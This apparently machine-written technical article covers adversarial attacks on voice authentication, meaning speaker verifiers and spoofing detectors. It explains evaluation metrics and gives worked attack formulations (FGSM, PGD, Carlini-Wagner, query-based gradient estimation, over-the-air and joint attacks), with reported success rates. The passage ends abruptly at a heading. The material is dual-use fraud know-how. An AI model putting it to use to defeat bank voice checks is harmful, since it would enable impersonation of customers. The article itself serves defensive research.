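# Adversarial training for speaker verification and voice anti-spoofing

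## Speaker verifiers, spoofing detectors and how their errors are measured

Adversarial training for speaker verification and voice anti-spoofing is a way to harden voice authentication against audio that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Banks and call centres use voice authentication to check that callers are the customers they claim to be. Such a system usually contains two models. A speaker verifier compares a new recording with the voice the customer enrolled earlier and accepts or rejects the claim, a task known as automatic speaker verification (ASV). A spoofing detector, or countermeasure (CM), distinguishes live human speech from speech that a machine has synthesised, converted or played back. Both models are now neural networks, and small calculated changes to a recording can make either give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, engineers alter recordings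 to fool the current model, then train it on them with the correct labels.

Error rates are the main measure of whether adversarial training works, and they are easier to understand after seeing how a system processes a recording during a login.

### One recording through a voice login

When a customer rings the bank and speaks for two seconds, software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures the energy of each frame in a set of frequency bands. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings of 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart and 80 bands on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. With these settings, two seconds of speech become a grid of just under 200 columns with 80 numbers in each.

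A neural network then reduces the grid to a speaker embedding, a vector of fixed length that summarises the voice however long the recording was. One common network for this is ECAPA-TDNN, which computes a representation of each frame, pools the frames by their statistics and maps the result to the vector. Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *SASV 2022*, used a version trained on more than 2,000 hours of celebrity interviews with 5,994 speakers. After such training, two recordings of one person should give vectors that point in similar directions, and the verifier measures this with the cosine of the angle between the enrolled vector **e** and the new vector **x**:

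s = (**e** · **x**) / (‖**e**‖ ‖**x**‖)

A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The verifier accepts the claim if s reaches a threshold.

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) sets out how decision theory gives the best threshold for scores that are log-likelihood ratios. A log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the customer is speaking than if someone else is. The threshold is log(C_fa / C_miss) − log(π / (1 − π)), where C_fa is the cost of letting a stranger in, C_miss is the cost of turning the customer away, and π is the prior probability that the caller is genuine. If C_fa is ten times C_miss and 99% of callers are genuine, the threshold is about −2.3. Strangers are so rare that the bank should accept even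 some recordings that are more probable if a stranger is speaking. A cosine score s is not a log-likelihood ratio, so engineers first calibrate it, commonly by fitting a straight line w₀ + w₁s to trials where they know whether the customer is speaking.

The same recording also goes to the spoofing detector. AASIST, a common baseline in this research, takes the raw waveform as input instead of mel bands. It combines evidence across time and frequency into one score, which is higher for bona fide speech (speech from a live human speaker). It does not use the enrolled recording, so it cannot distinguish the customer from any other live caller.

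### Joining the two decisions

Papers call the joint task spoofing-robust or spoofing-aware speaker verification (SASV). The simplest combined system is a cascade, in which the detector acts as a gate. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that outputs the verifier's score if the detector's score reaches a threshold, and otherwise outputs minus infinity, which no later threshold can accept. Callers must therefore pass both tests, and a genuine customer whom the detector rejects by mistake is refused however well the voice matches.

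Fusion keeps the two models but merges their scores into a single number before anything is decided. A plain average is a poor choice here, since the models answer different questions and a very good voice match can make up for clear signs of synthesis. Kurnaz and colleagues discuss a non-linear rule for calibrated scores a (verifier) and b (detector):

s = −log[(1 − ρ)e^(−a) + ρe^(−b)]

Here ρ is the assumed share of spoofs among all false claims. If a = 5, b = −5 and ρ = 0.5, the average is 0, which favors neither accepting nor rejecting, while the rule gives about −4.3 because the lower score dominates. Fusion can also happen a stage earlier, when a small network computes the score from both models' embeddings.

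An integrated system uses one model that takes both the enrolled and the new recording and learns the whole task, so engineers do not have to retune a separate verifier and detector to work together. However, it is hard to tell whether the model rejected a recording because it came from the wrong speaker or because it was synthetic. Tan and colleagues reduce that problem by having their model score three classes (customer, other speaker, spoof) before it converts the scores into one decision.

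### Three kinds of false claim

The simplest kind of false claimant is another person speaking normally. Papers call this a non-target or "zero-effort" trial because the caller doesn't try to sound like the customer. Engineers originally built verifiers for this case.

A spoof is synthetic, converted or replayed speech that someone presents as the customer's. Voice conversion changes one person's recording into another's voice, text-to-speech generates the voice from text, and replay needs only a recording and a loudspeaker. Human mimics exist too, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, note that they have received the least attention, because good mimicry takes special skill. (A mimic is also a live speaker, so a spoofing detector is of no use against one.)

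An adversarial example is audio that an attacker has altered by optimisation to make a model err, usually with little audible change. A spoof gets past the verifier by resembling the customer, whereas an adversarial example exploits the way a particular model computes its score and may still sound like somebody else to a human listener. The literature does not always separate the two. Kurnaz and colleagues count adversarial attacks among spoofing attacks, and an attacker can also apply the alteration to a recording that is already a spoof.

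Much of the public data on spoofs comes from ASVspoof, a series of open challenges. The 2015 edition covered synthetic and converted speech, and the 2017 edition covered replay. The 2019 edition, described in *ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019), covered all three in two tracks. In the logical access track, the attacker injects synthetic or converted speech directly into the system. In the physical access track, the attacker replays a recording to a microphone in a simulated room. In 2021 the organisers sent speech over real telephone networks, replayed it in real rooms and added a deepfake task with compressed audio and no verifier. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the fifth edition drew on almost 2,000 speakers using their own recording equipment, whereas earlier editions had about 100 in studio conditions, and that it was the first to include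 adversarial attacks.

### The equal error rate

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of genuine claims that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it accepts. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false acceptances. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

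In an invented example, ten genuine attempts score 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.41. Ten attempts by other people speaking normally score 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05. The system accepts any score at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Genuine claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
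| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 20%, so the EER is 20%. Real verifiers do much better. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in an earlier overview also titled *ASVspoof 5*, report that the organisers' verifier in the ASVspoof 5 challenge had an EER of about 5% when tested without spoofs. The EER of a spoofing detector working alone is calculated the same way, with bona fide recordings in place of genuine claims and spoofs in place of false ones.

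### Adding spoofs: SASV-EER

A combined system has to reject both other speakers and spoofs. SASV-EER is the equal error rate when trials from both groups are pooled into one set to reject.

The example can be extended with ten invented spoofs, which the verifier, used without a detector, scores 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68, 0.64, 0.59, 0.57, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.36. At a threshold of 0.60, the verifier rejects three of the ten genuine claims and accepts six of the twenty false ones (one ordinary speaker and five spoofs). Both error rates are 30%, so the SASV-EER is 30%. When the spoofs are the only false claims, the two error rates are equal at a threshold of 0.65, giving an EER of 40%.

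So the same verifier has an EER of 20%, 30% or 40% depending on what the test set contains. With the same model, a larger share of spoofs would move the pooled EER towards 40%, and a smaller share would move it towards 20%. Shim and colleagues strongly advise against SASV-EER for this reason. They recommend that anyone who must report EERs give one for other speakers (SV-EER) and one for spoofs (SPF-EER). SPF-EER is not the same measure as the EER of a stand-alone detector because, according to the evaluation plan *SASV Challenge 2022* (2022), a combined system scores pairs of enrolled and new recordings, while a detector alone scores single recordings.

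The pooled figure does show how much a detector can help. In the challenge that Jung and colleagues ran on the 2019 logical access data, the verifier alone had an EER of 1.63% without spoofs and a SASV-EER of 23.83% with them. Adding the raw detector score to the cosine lowered the SASV-EER only to 19.31%, because the detector's scores were unbounded while a cosine stays between −1 and 1, so the two scales were incompatible. Mapping the detector's scores to the range from 0 to 1 first gave 1.71%, and the winning entry reached 0.13%. The three best entries had similarly low error rates for other speakers and for spoofs, so the mix of trials hardly affected their pooled figures.

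### Putting a price on each error: a-DCF

An EER treats a rejected customer and an accepted fraudster as equally bad, and few banks would agree. The architecture-agnostic detection cost function, or a-DCF, which Shim and colleagues proposed, lets the evaluator set the prices:

a-DCF(t) = C_miss · π_tar · P_miss(t) + C_fa,non · π_non · P_fa,non(t) + C_fa,spf · π_spf · P_fa,spf(t)

The first term covers genuine users whom the system rejects at threshold t. It multiplies the cost of one such miss by the assumed share of genuine users among all callers and by the miss rate. The second term does the same for other speakers whom the system accepts, and the third for spoofs it accepts. The shares π are assumptions about where the system will be used, so they do not depend on the mix of trials in the test set.

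Because the sum is hard to interpret by itself, Shim and colleagues divide it by the cost of accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is lower. A result of 1 means that the system does no better than that fixed answer. Papers usually report the minimum over all thresholds, called min a-DCF.

ASVspoof 5 assumed that 94.05% of claims are genuine, 0.95% come from other speakers and 5% are spoofs, and it gave a miss a weight of 1 and either kind of false acceptance a weight of 10. After the division, the formula becomes roughly 1.58 · P_miss + 0.16 · P_fa,non + 0.84 · P_fa,spf. For the invented scores, the minimum is about 0.80, at a threshold of 0.40. That threshold accepts nine of the ten spoofs, but it is still the best on average because the penalty for rejecting more customers would outweigh the gain from blocking more spoofs.

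Before a-DCF, the usual measure was the tandem detection cost function, t-DCF, which became the main metric of the ASVspoof challenge series in 2019. Like a-DCF, it adds up weighted errors, but it assumes a cascade in which the verifier and the detector must both accept. It needs a separate score from each, so it cannot be used to evaluate an integrated model that gives only one score.

On the ASVspoof 5 data, the organisers' verifier had a min a-DCF of 0.69 without a detector. The best entry limited to the challenge's own training data and VoxCeleb2, a public collection of celebrity interviews, reached 0.28, and the best entry with pre-trained speech models reached 0.076. All the leading entries fused separate models. The integrated model of Tan and colleagues scored about 0.60 on the same data. This gap is weak evidence that fusion is the better design, because the leading entries combined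 up to a dozen detectors with a verifier, and among the organisers' own baselines the integrated model (0.57) beat the fused one (0.68).

"Minimum" means that the evaluator picked the threshold after seeing the right answers, which is also true of the EER. A bank has to fix its threshold in advance. The detector with the lowest EER in ASVspoof 5, 2.59%, accepted every spoof at the threshold the organisers had set beforehand, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and the threshold was about −0.64. Wang and colleagues showed in 2026 that a simple rescaling of the scores largely fixed this.

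### Averages and worst cases

Every error rate in these measures is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of trials where that error was possible in a fixed list of recordings, so it depends on which recordings are in the list. When Wang and colleagues tested four of the best ASVspoof 5 detectors on a sample of that challenge's data, the detectors' EERs were between 3.3% and 4.3%. On samples from the 2019 logical access data, which differed from the ASVspoof 5 data but had not been crafted to fool these detectors, the same four had EERs between 16% and 27%.

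Pooling also hides differences within a list. In the 2019 logical access test, Todisco and colleagues measured an EER of 2.48% for their verifier without spoofs. One kind of spoof raised it to 3.92%, and another raised it to almost 65%. Spoofs of the second kind therefore tended to score higher than real customers.

The ordinary false acceptance rate counts a recording x as an error if its score s(x) reaches the threshold t. But an attacker can try many alterations and keep the one that works, so the worst-case rate counts x as an error if *any* altered version x + δ has a score that reaches t. Here δ can change each sample by at most a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget.

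The two rates can differ greatly. In the invented example, the system accepts two of the ten ordinary speakers at a threshold of 0.50. If an inaudible alteration could raise each of their scores by 0.40, the system would accept nine, while the EER on the unaltered recordings would still be 20%. Researchers cannot try every possible δ on a large network, so they usually run a particular attack and either count how often it succeeds or compute an EER on the altered recordings. Such a count gives only a lower bound on the worst case, since a stronger attack may succeed on recordings where the first one failed.

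## Crafted audio that fools the verifier or the spoofing detector alone

Neural verifiers and detectors are differentiable, so an attacker with a copy of the model can find the δ that moves its score furthest with little guesswork. The attacker calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each audio sample, then shifts every sample in the direction that moves the score as intended. The model's parameters stay fixed during the attack. Training uses the same calculation to adjust those parameters instead of the recordings, which reduces the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are.

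### The attack as an optimisation problem

For a recording x with the correct label y, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, write the problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where L is the loss and θ stands for the model's parameters. The condition limits the largest change to any single value, which papers call an ℓ∞ budget. Some attacks use an ℓ2 budget instead, which limits the total energy of the change, so a few samples can move a lot if the rest barely move.

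Against a verifier, the attacker can work on the cosine score directly. An impostor raises it until it reaches the threshold, and someone who wants a genuine claim to fail lowers it. In the invented example with a threshold of 0.50, the stranger who scored 0.38 needs to gain 0.12, while the genuine customer who scored 0.58 is refused after losing slightly more than 0.08. If **z** is the embedding of the altered recording and **e** the enrolled one, the slope of the score s with respect to **z** is

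∂s/∂**z** = (**e**/‖**e**‖ − s · **z**/‖**z**‖) / ‖**z**‖

This vector is at right angles to **z**, so it turns the embedding towards the enrolled voice without lengthening it. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in a network, then converts the vector into a slope for each audio sample. The formula contains **e**, so an attacker who knows the whole model still needs the stored embedding or a recording of the customer.

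Against a spoofing detector, Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, start from a spoof v that the detector correctly rejects. The attacker looks for a δ within the budget such that s(v + δ) ≥ τ, where s is now the detector's score for bona fide speech and τ its threshold. There is no need to synthesise a better fake, only to push an existing one across the boundary. (To get through a whole login, the altered spoof must still sound like the customer to the verifier, which calls for a joint objective.)

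### FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, treats the loss as a straight line near x. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, derive it this way. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss for value i, the loss changes by about the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives

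δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Two seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 32,000 values. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to each value has the same size, g. FGSM then changes the loss by about 32,000εg, because the contributions from all the values add up. With random noise of the same loudness, the contributions mostly cancel, so the loss typically changes by only √32,000 · εg, or about 179εg. The crafted noise is therefore about 179 times as effective in this simplified case.

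A network's loss is not really a straight line, so one long step often misses better alterations. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes short steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here α is the step size, and the clip operation moves any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value. Because PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, attackers often run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes PGD alongside a common variant that adds momentum, so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

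The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest alteration that works. For a detector with one output Z for each class, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_spoof(x + δ) − Z_bona(x + δ), −κ)

The first term penalises the energy of the alteration. The second falls as the bona fide output rises relative to the spoof output, and stops falling once the bona fide output exceeds the spoof output by κ. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger κ gives a wider safety margin but adds more noise. Against a verifier, the gap between threshold and score, t − s(x + δ), can replace the difference between outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) includes all three methods in a benchmark of twelve detectors.

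### How loud a budget is

Waveform software usually scales audio so that samples lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.06 and the attacker may change each sample by 0.002. FGSM uses the whole budget on practically every sample, so the root-mean-square level of its alteration is also 0.002. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the alteration, is

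SNR = 20 log₁₀(0.06 / 0.002) ≈ 29.5 dB

The speech has 900 times the power of the alteration. PGD often leaves some samples short of the limit, which makes its alterations somewhat quieter. With ε = 0.001 the speech-to-alteration ratio would be about 35.6 dB, and with ε = 0.01 it could be as low as 15.6 dB. The same ε is more intrusive on a quiet recording, because halving the level of the speech lowers the ratio by 6 dB.

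*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that Joshi and colleagues reduced a speaker recognition model's accuracy to almost zero in 2021 with full access to the model and ε = 0.001, a budget at the low end of this range. The survey also covers a comparison by Jati and colleagues in which Carlini-Wagner gave the highest signal-to-noise ratio of the three methods.

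The ratio is only a rough guide to what people hear, because it averages over the whole recording. Hiss that a loud vowel hides may be obvious in a pause. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, therefore treat listening tests as the most direct measure of whether an alteration is noticeable.

### What the attacker knows

All the formulas so far assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. In *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, Das, Tian and colleagues (2020) question how realistic this is, and ask whether someone with full access to a system would need crafted audio at all. Kayhan and Yan defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything but the key is public. A defence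 that survives a white-box attacker should also hold against weaker ones. Both points seem right. White-box results measure how fragile a model is, but give little indication of how often a bank will face such an attack.

In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the target model's parameters crafts audio against a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. The attacker may need no contact with the target before the final attempt. The attack can work because models that learn the same task from similar data often share weaknesses. Lan and colleagues distinguish transfer between models that differ in training data, input features or architecture. Kamel and colleagues report that QFA2SR, a transfer attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, succeeded in up to 89.3% of attempts against commercial services, including Microsoft Azure.

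The other option is to query the target and learn from its replies. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the slopes by adding a small random noise u to the recording, subtracting the same noise from a second copy, and comparing the two scores. Averaged over n such noises, weighted by the difference each one makes, this gives

gradient ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σⱼ [s(x + σuⱼ) − s(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

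where σ is the size of the noise. With 50 noises per step and 100 steps, that already means 10,000 queries. FakeBob, a well-known attack on speaker verifiers from 2021, relies on this kind of estimate and needs at least that many, by the count of Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*. A bank that limits failed attempts would stop it long before then.

Hwang and colleagues drastically reduced the number of queries by training a network to turn speaker embeddings back into speech. The attacker can then search a relatively small set of voice characteristics instead of tens of thousands of audio samples. One version succeeded in up to 91.65% of attempts with 50 queries and no recording of the victim. Because the resulting audio doesn't have to stay close to any original recording, it is closer to a synthetic spoof than to an adversarial example in the strict sense. The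 attack also needs the verifier's scores, but Hwang and colleagues point out that some cloud services include them in their replies even when the user's screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected".

The labels for these situations vary. Das and colleagues call an attack black-box if the attacker sees either scores or decisions, while Kamel and colleagues call it grey-box if the attacker sees scores and black-box if the attacker sees only decisions. Separately, an attack designed around a known defence is called adaptive.

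### Altered spectrograms and altered waveforms

The first attacks on both kinds of model changed the grid of frequency measurements the network takes as input, rather than the sound itself. That is a weaker demonstration, because a caller can send only sound, and the bank's own software computes the grid from it.

Not every grid corresponds to a sound. With 25-millisecond frames that start 10 milliseconds apart, neighbouring columns share 15 milliseconds of audio, so the numbers in one column constrain those in the next. FGSM changes each cell separately, without accounting for this constraint. The attacker then has to construct a waveform whose grid is close to the altered one, and the grid that the bank's software computes from that waveform lacks part of the alteration. The grid also usually omits phase, the timing of each frequency component within its cycle, so the attacker must estimate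 it or take it from the original recording.

An attack on the waveform avoids these problems because it treats the spectrogram computation as the first layer of the network and follows the gradients through it to the individual audio samples. It produces a file that the attacker can send or play. Its perturbation budget is also easier to interpret than one in spectrogram units, which depend on the features and their scaling.

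### Kreuk and colleagues on a verifier, 2018

Kreuk and colleagues knew of no earlier attack of this kind on speaker verification when they published theirs. Their verifier was a recurrent network that turned each recording into an embedding, averaged the enrolment embeddings, took the cosine between that average and the test embedding, and converted it to a probability with a learned scale and offset. They trained two versions on each of two collections, YOHO (short fixed phrases) and NTIMIT (telephone-quality speech). One version used mel-band energies and the other used MFCCs, a compact summary of the same bands. The attack applied FGSM to the features of the test recording, with ε between 0.2 and 0.3 in feature units, and left the enrolment recordings unchanged.

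| Training data and features | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False acceptances before | False acceptances after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel | 85.5% | 37.5% | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 87.5% | 25.8% | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT, mel | 84.3% | 24.4% | 11.0% | 79.2% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.1% | 10.2% | 1.7% | 82.1% |

These verifiers were poor by later standards, which Kreuk and colleagues attributed to a lack of training data (YOHO has about 16 hours of speech). One step was enough to make most false claims succeed. The white-box figures seem to come from feeding altered features straight into the network. The YOHO model with MFCCs was 87.5% accurate on unaltered recordings in this test but 81% accurate in a later one, where the researchers rebuilt the unaltered audio from features.

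The transfer tests used reconstructed audio, and the attack was weaker. Audio crafted against the YOHO mel model reduced the accuracy of the YOHO MFCC model from 81% to 62.25% and raised its false acceptances from 16% to 46%. In a second test, Kreuk and colleagues attacked the YOHO MFCC model with audio crafted against the NTIMIT mel model. Accuracy fell from 81.55% to 58.93%, and false acceptances rose from 12% to 46%. They call this a cross-dataset attack, although the features differed as well. Compared with the white-box attack on the same MFCC model, the combination of an unfamiliar model and reconstructed audio reduced the effect by about two thirds, but the model still accepted nearly half of the false claims.

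In the listening test, eight people each heard the same 50 pairs of original and altered audio clips. After each pair, they heard one of the two clips again and said which it was. They were right in 54% of the 400 judgements, which is hard to tell from guessing. But both clips in a pair had been through the same reconstruction, which leaves its own artefacts, so the test does not establish that the altered audio would pass for an untouched recording.

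### Liu and colleagues on spoofing detectors, 2019

A year later, Liu and colleagues applied the same methods to spoofing detectors. They trained three models, modeled on strong entries to the 2019 ASVspoof challenge, on the challenge's logical access data. Two were light convolutional networks (LCNN) with about 10 million and 0.5 million parameters, and the third, SENet12, was a residual network about the size of the smaller LCNN. The input was a log power spectrogram. PGD ran with five random restarts, and its step size was the budget divided by the number of steps, so it could move no further in total than FGSM does in its single step. The white-box EERs were as follows.

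| Detector | No attack | ε = 0.1, FGSM / PGD | ε = 1, FGSM / PGD | ε = 5, FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 4.7% / 6.3% | 36.5% / 54.4% | 48.5% / 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 7.6% / 17.4% | 34.7% / 73.6% | 48.4% / 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 7.7% / 13.9% | 24.9% / 62.7% | 51.6% / 87.2% |

An EER of 50% means that the scores no longer separate spoofs from bona fide speech. At 93.1%, most spoofs score higher than most bona fide recordings. This reversal may come partly from how the attack is set up. The objective uses each recording's own label, so if it is applied to bona fide speech too, it lowers those scores while raising the scores of spoofs, whereas a real attacker controls only the spoofs.

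The results depend heavily on the attack and its budget. In their overview a year later, Das and colleagues summarised the result for the larger LCNN as a rise from 3.87% to 4.69%. That figure is correct for FGSM at the smallest budget, but it doesn't show the effect of PGD on the same detector at the largest. The budgets are in units of log power, so their size depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, ε = 5 would allow the power in a cell to change by a factor of about 148, and on a decibel scale by a factor of about 3.

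Liu and colleagues rebuilt the sound from the altered spectrogram and the original recording's phase. Five listeners compared 50 pairs made by attacking LCNN-big with PGD at ε = 5, and were right 48.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

The attacks also transferred between all three detectors. PGD was usually more effective than FGSM, both on the models it was crafted against and on the others. Audio crafted against LCNN-big raised the error rates of both small detectors more than audio crafted against either small detector raised LCNN-big's. It also worked better on LCNN-small than on SENet12, which has a different architecture. These results suggest that an attacker would benefit from using a large substitute model that resembles the target, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

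### Detectors since then

Later attackers have relied less on resemblance between models. In 2025 work described by Kamel and colleagues, Hai and colleagues trained a substitute to imitate the target detector and crafted audio against the substitute. The reported success rates were above 90% against AASIST and RawNet2, another detector that works on the raw waveform. An earlier attack by the same group changed only silence and background noise and succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the detectors it fooled must have relied partly on sound unrelated to the voice. Malafide and Malacopula instead use filters that the attacker prepares in advance and applies to recordings without re-optimising them for each one.

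*FoeGlass* (2026) describes a search for synthetic speech, with no added noise, that a particular detector misses. In almost all cases, samples found with one detector also fooled the others more often than samples made without feedback from any detector. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 data, which includes speech from the VITS synthesiser, did relatively well against VITS speech. Such failures come from gaps in the training data, which more varied spoofs can fill. In a white-box attack, by contrast, the attacker calculates new alterations for whatever model the training produces. In October 2026, Kayhan and Yan still described detectors as vulnerable to these attacks, and tested three that alter the waveform against three detectors.

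### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

If a system accepts only live microphone input, the attacker must play the altered recording aloud. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the signal, possibly by more than the attack did. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the attack's effect survives playback and released the recordings as AdvSV 2.0, a dataset of about 630,000 altered samples totaling 800 hours.

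The attacks targeted four verifiers trained on VoxCeleb2, all with EERs of roughly 1 to 2% on ordinary speech. Each attack altered a clip of one speaker, about four seconds long, to try to make the verifier accept it as another speaker. PGD perturbed the waveform with ε = 0.01, in at most 20 steps of 0.0005. An attempt succeeded if the score reached the verifier's fixed threshold. The table gives the share of successful attempts when the file went directly into the verifier.

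| Audio crafted against | RawNet3 | ECAPA-TDNN | ResNet | x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 100% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 72.0% | 100% | 49.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet | 36.9% | 41.8% | 100% | 62.4% |
| x-vector | 51.1% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 100% |
| All except the target | 88.9% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 88.2% |

The white-box attack, in which the attacker has the verifier's parameters, succeeded every time, even though these verifiers are far more accurate than those of 2018.

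Attacks transfer unevenly between models. Audio crafted against ECAPA-TDNN fooled RawNet3 in 72% of attempts, but audio crafted against RawNet3 fooled ECAPA-TDNN in only 14.3%. RawNet3 learns its own features from the waveform, while the other three models use MFCCs. For every target, audio crafted against three models at once succeeded more often than audio crafted against the best single substitute, by an average of 14.5 percentage points. These figures may be too low, because the attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the models it was crafted against, and an attacker who continued could fool them by a wider margin.

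For the playback tests, Wang and colleagues used three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300 and three mobile phones as microphones. The white-box attack's success rate fell from 100% to 33.5% on average against RawNet3, but did not fall against the other three verifiers. They attribute the difference to RawNet3's learned features, which they consider more sensitive to distortion than MFCCs. Success rates for the attacks crafted against all models except the target fell by 6 to 13 percentage points, to between 58 and 80%.

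Attackers can also account for the distortion that playback causes. Wang and colleagues trained a network on pairs of clean and replayed recordings to predict how a file will sound after playback. The modified attack starts from a simulated replay, checks after each PGD step whether the verifier would still accept the altered file after another simulated replay, and stops only when it would. This doubled the white-box success rate on RawNet3 to 66.9%. In black-box attacks, the success rate rose from 57.8% to 75.8% on ECAPA-TDNN, but only from 79.5% to 80.8% on RawNet3.

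These results are worse for defenders than the survey by Kamel and colleagues suggests. It concludes that adversarial alterations often fail when played aloud, though its own examples are mixed. Li and colleagues' 2020 attack had a success rate of 98% in digital simulation and 50% after playback, while a 2022 attack called PhyTalker reached 85% over the air. Test conditions probably explain much of the spread, and those in the 2025 study favoured the attacker, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. The limit on the size of the alterations, ε, was also generous. Wang and colleagues describe the alterations as imperceptible, but at a speech level of 0.06 their ε could mean a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 16 dB. An attacker calling a bank would also have to get the alteration through the telephone network, where compression and jitter degrade it further.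 Lan and colleagues rank that as harder than an attack across a room.

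## Attacks that fool both models at once

In a cascade, one recording has to get past both the verifier and the spoofing detector. An attacker could alter their own voice until the verifier accepts it, and the detector might accept it too because the speech is human. But *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2021) points out that the recording would still sound like the attacker, so a bank employee who listened to the call after the customer disputed a transfer would notice the fraud. Attacks on combined systems therefore usually start from a spoof that already sounds like the customer and alter it so that the detector accepts it too. Kamel and colleagues call this adversarial spoofing.

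### The joint loss

If x is the spoof and **e** is the customer's enrolled embedding, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that solves

minimise L_ver(x + δ, **e**) + λ · L_det(x + δ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The verifier loss L_ver falls as the verifier's score for the customer rises, and the detector loss L_det falls as the detector's score for bona fide speech rises. The weight λ sets how much the second aim counts against the first. The attempt succeeds only if both scores reach their thresholds:

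s_ver(x + δ, **e**) ≥ t_ver and s_det(x + δ) ≥ t_det

A low total loss doesn't guarantee that an alteration fools both models. An alteration that clears the verifier's threshold by a wide margin and narrowly misses the detector's can have a lower total loss than one that just clears both.

The two aims can also conflict. Suppose that raising one audio sample slightly would lower the verifier loss at a rate of 3 and raise the detector loss at a rate of 2. With λ = 1, the attack raises the sample, which helps against the verifier but hurts against the detector. With λ = 2, it lowers the sample, which has the opposite effects. The detector loss does not depend on whose voice it is, so an attack that removes traces of synthesis may also remove what makes the voice recognisable. But Kassis and Hengartner argue that the aims can sometimes agree. A spoof is an imperfect copy of the customer's voice,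 so moving it closer to a real recording of the customer may also remove some traces of synthesis.

### How two success rates combine

Suppose an attacker alters 100 spoofs, and the verifier accepts 70 of them while the detector accepts 40. Between 10 and 40 will pass both, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

| Relation between the two outcomes | Pass both |
|---|---|
| Overlap as small as possible | 10 |
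| Verifier accepts 45% of the spoofs that fool the detector | 18 |
| Independent: verifier accepts 70% of them, as it does overall | 28 |
| Verifier accepts all of them | 40 |

Multiplying the separate success rates against the two models gives the rate at which attacks fool both only if the two outcomes are independent. In this example, testing the models separately shows only that the joint rate is between 10% and 40%, a range too wide to be of much use to a bank.

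In the 2021 experiments, spoofs that fooled a detector were less likely to fool the verifier, even before anyone altered them. The verifier accepted 71.65% of the unaltered spoofs, and the three detectors each accepted roughly 4 to 8%. If these errors were independent, the verifier and a given detector would both accept about 3.1 to 5.8% of the spoofs, but the measured rates were 1.45 to 3.9%. The verifier accepted only about a third to a half of the spoofs that a detector missed, so these were probably poorer copies of the voice.

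### A network that leaves the voice alone

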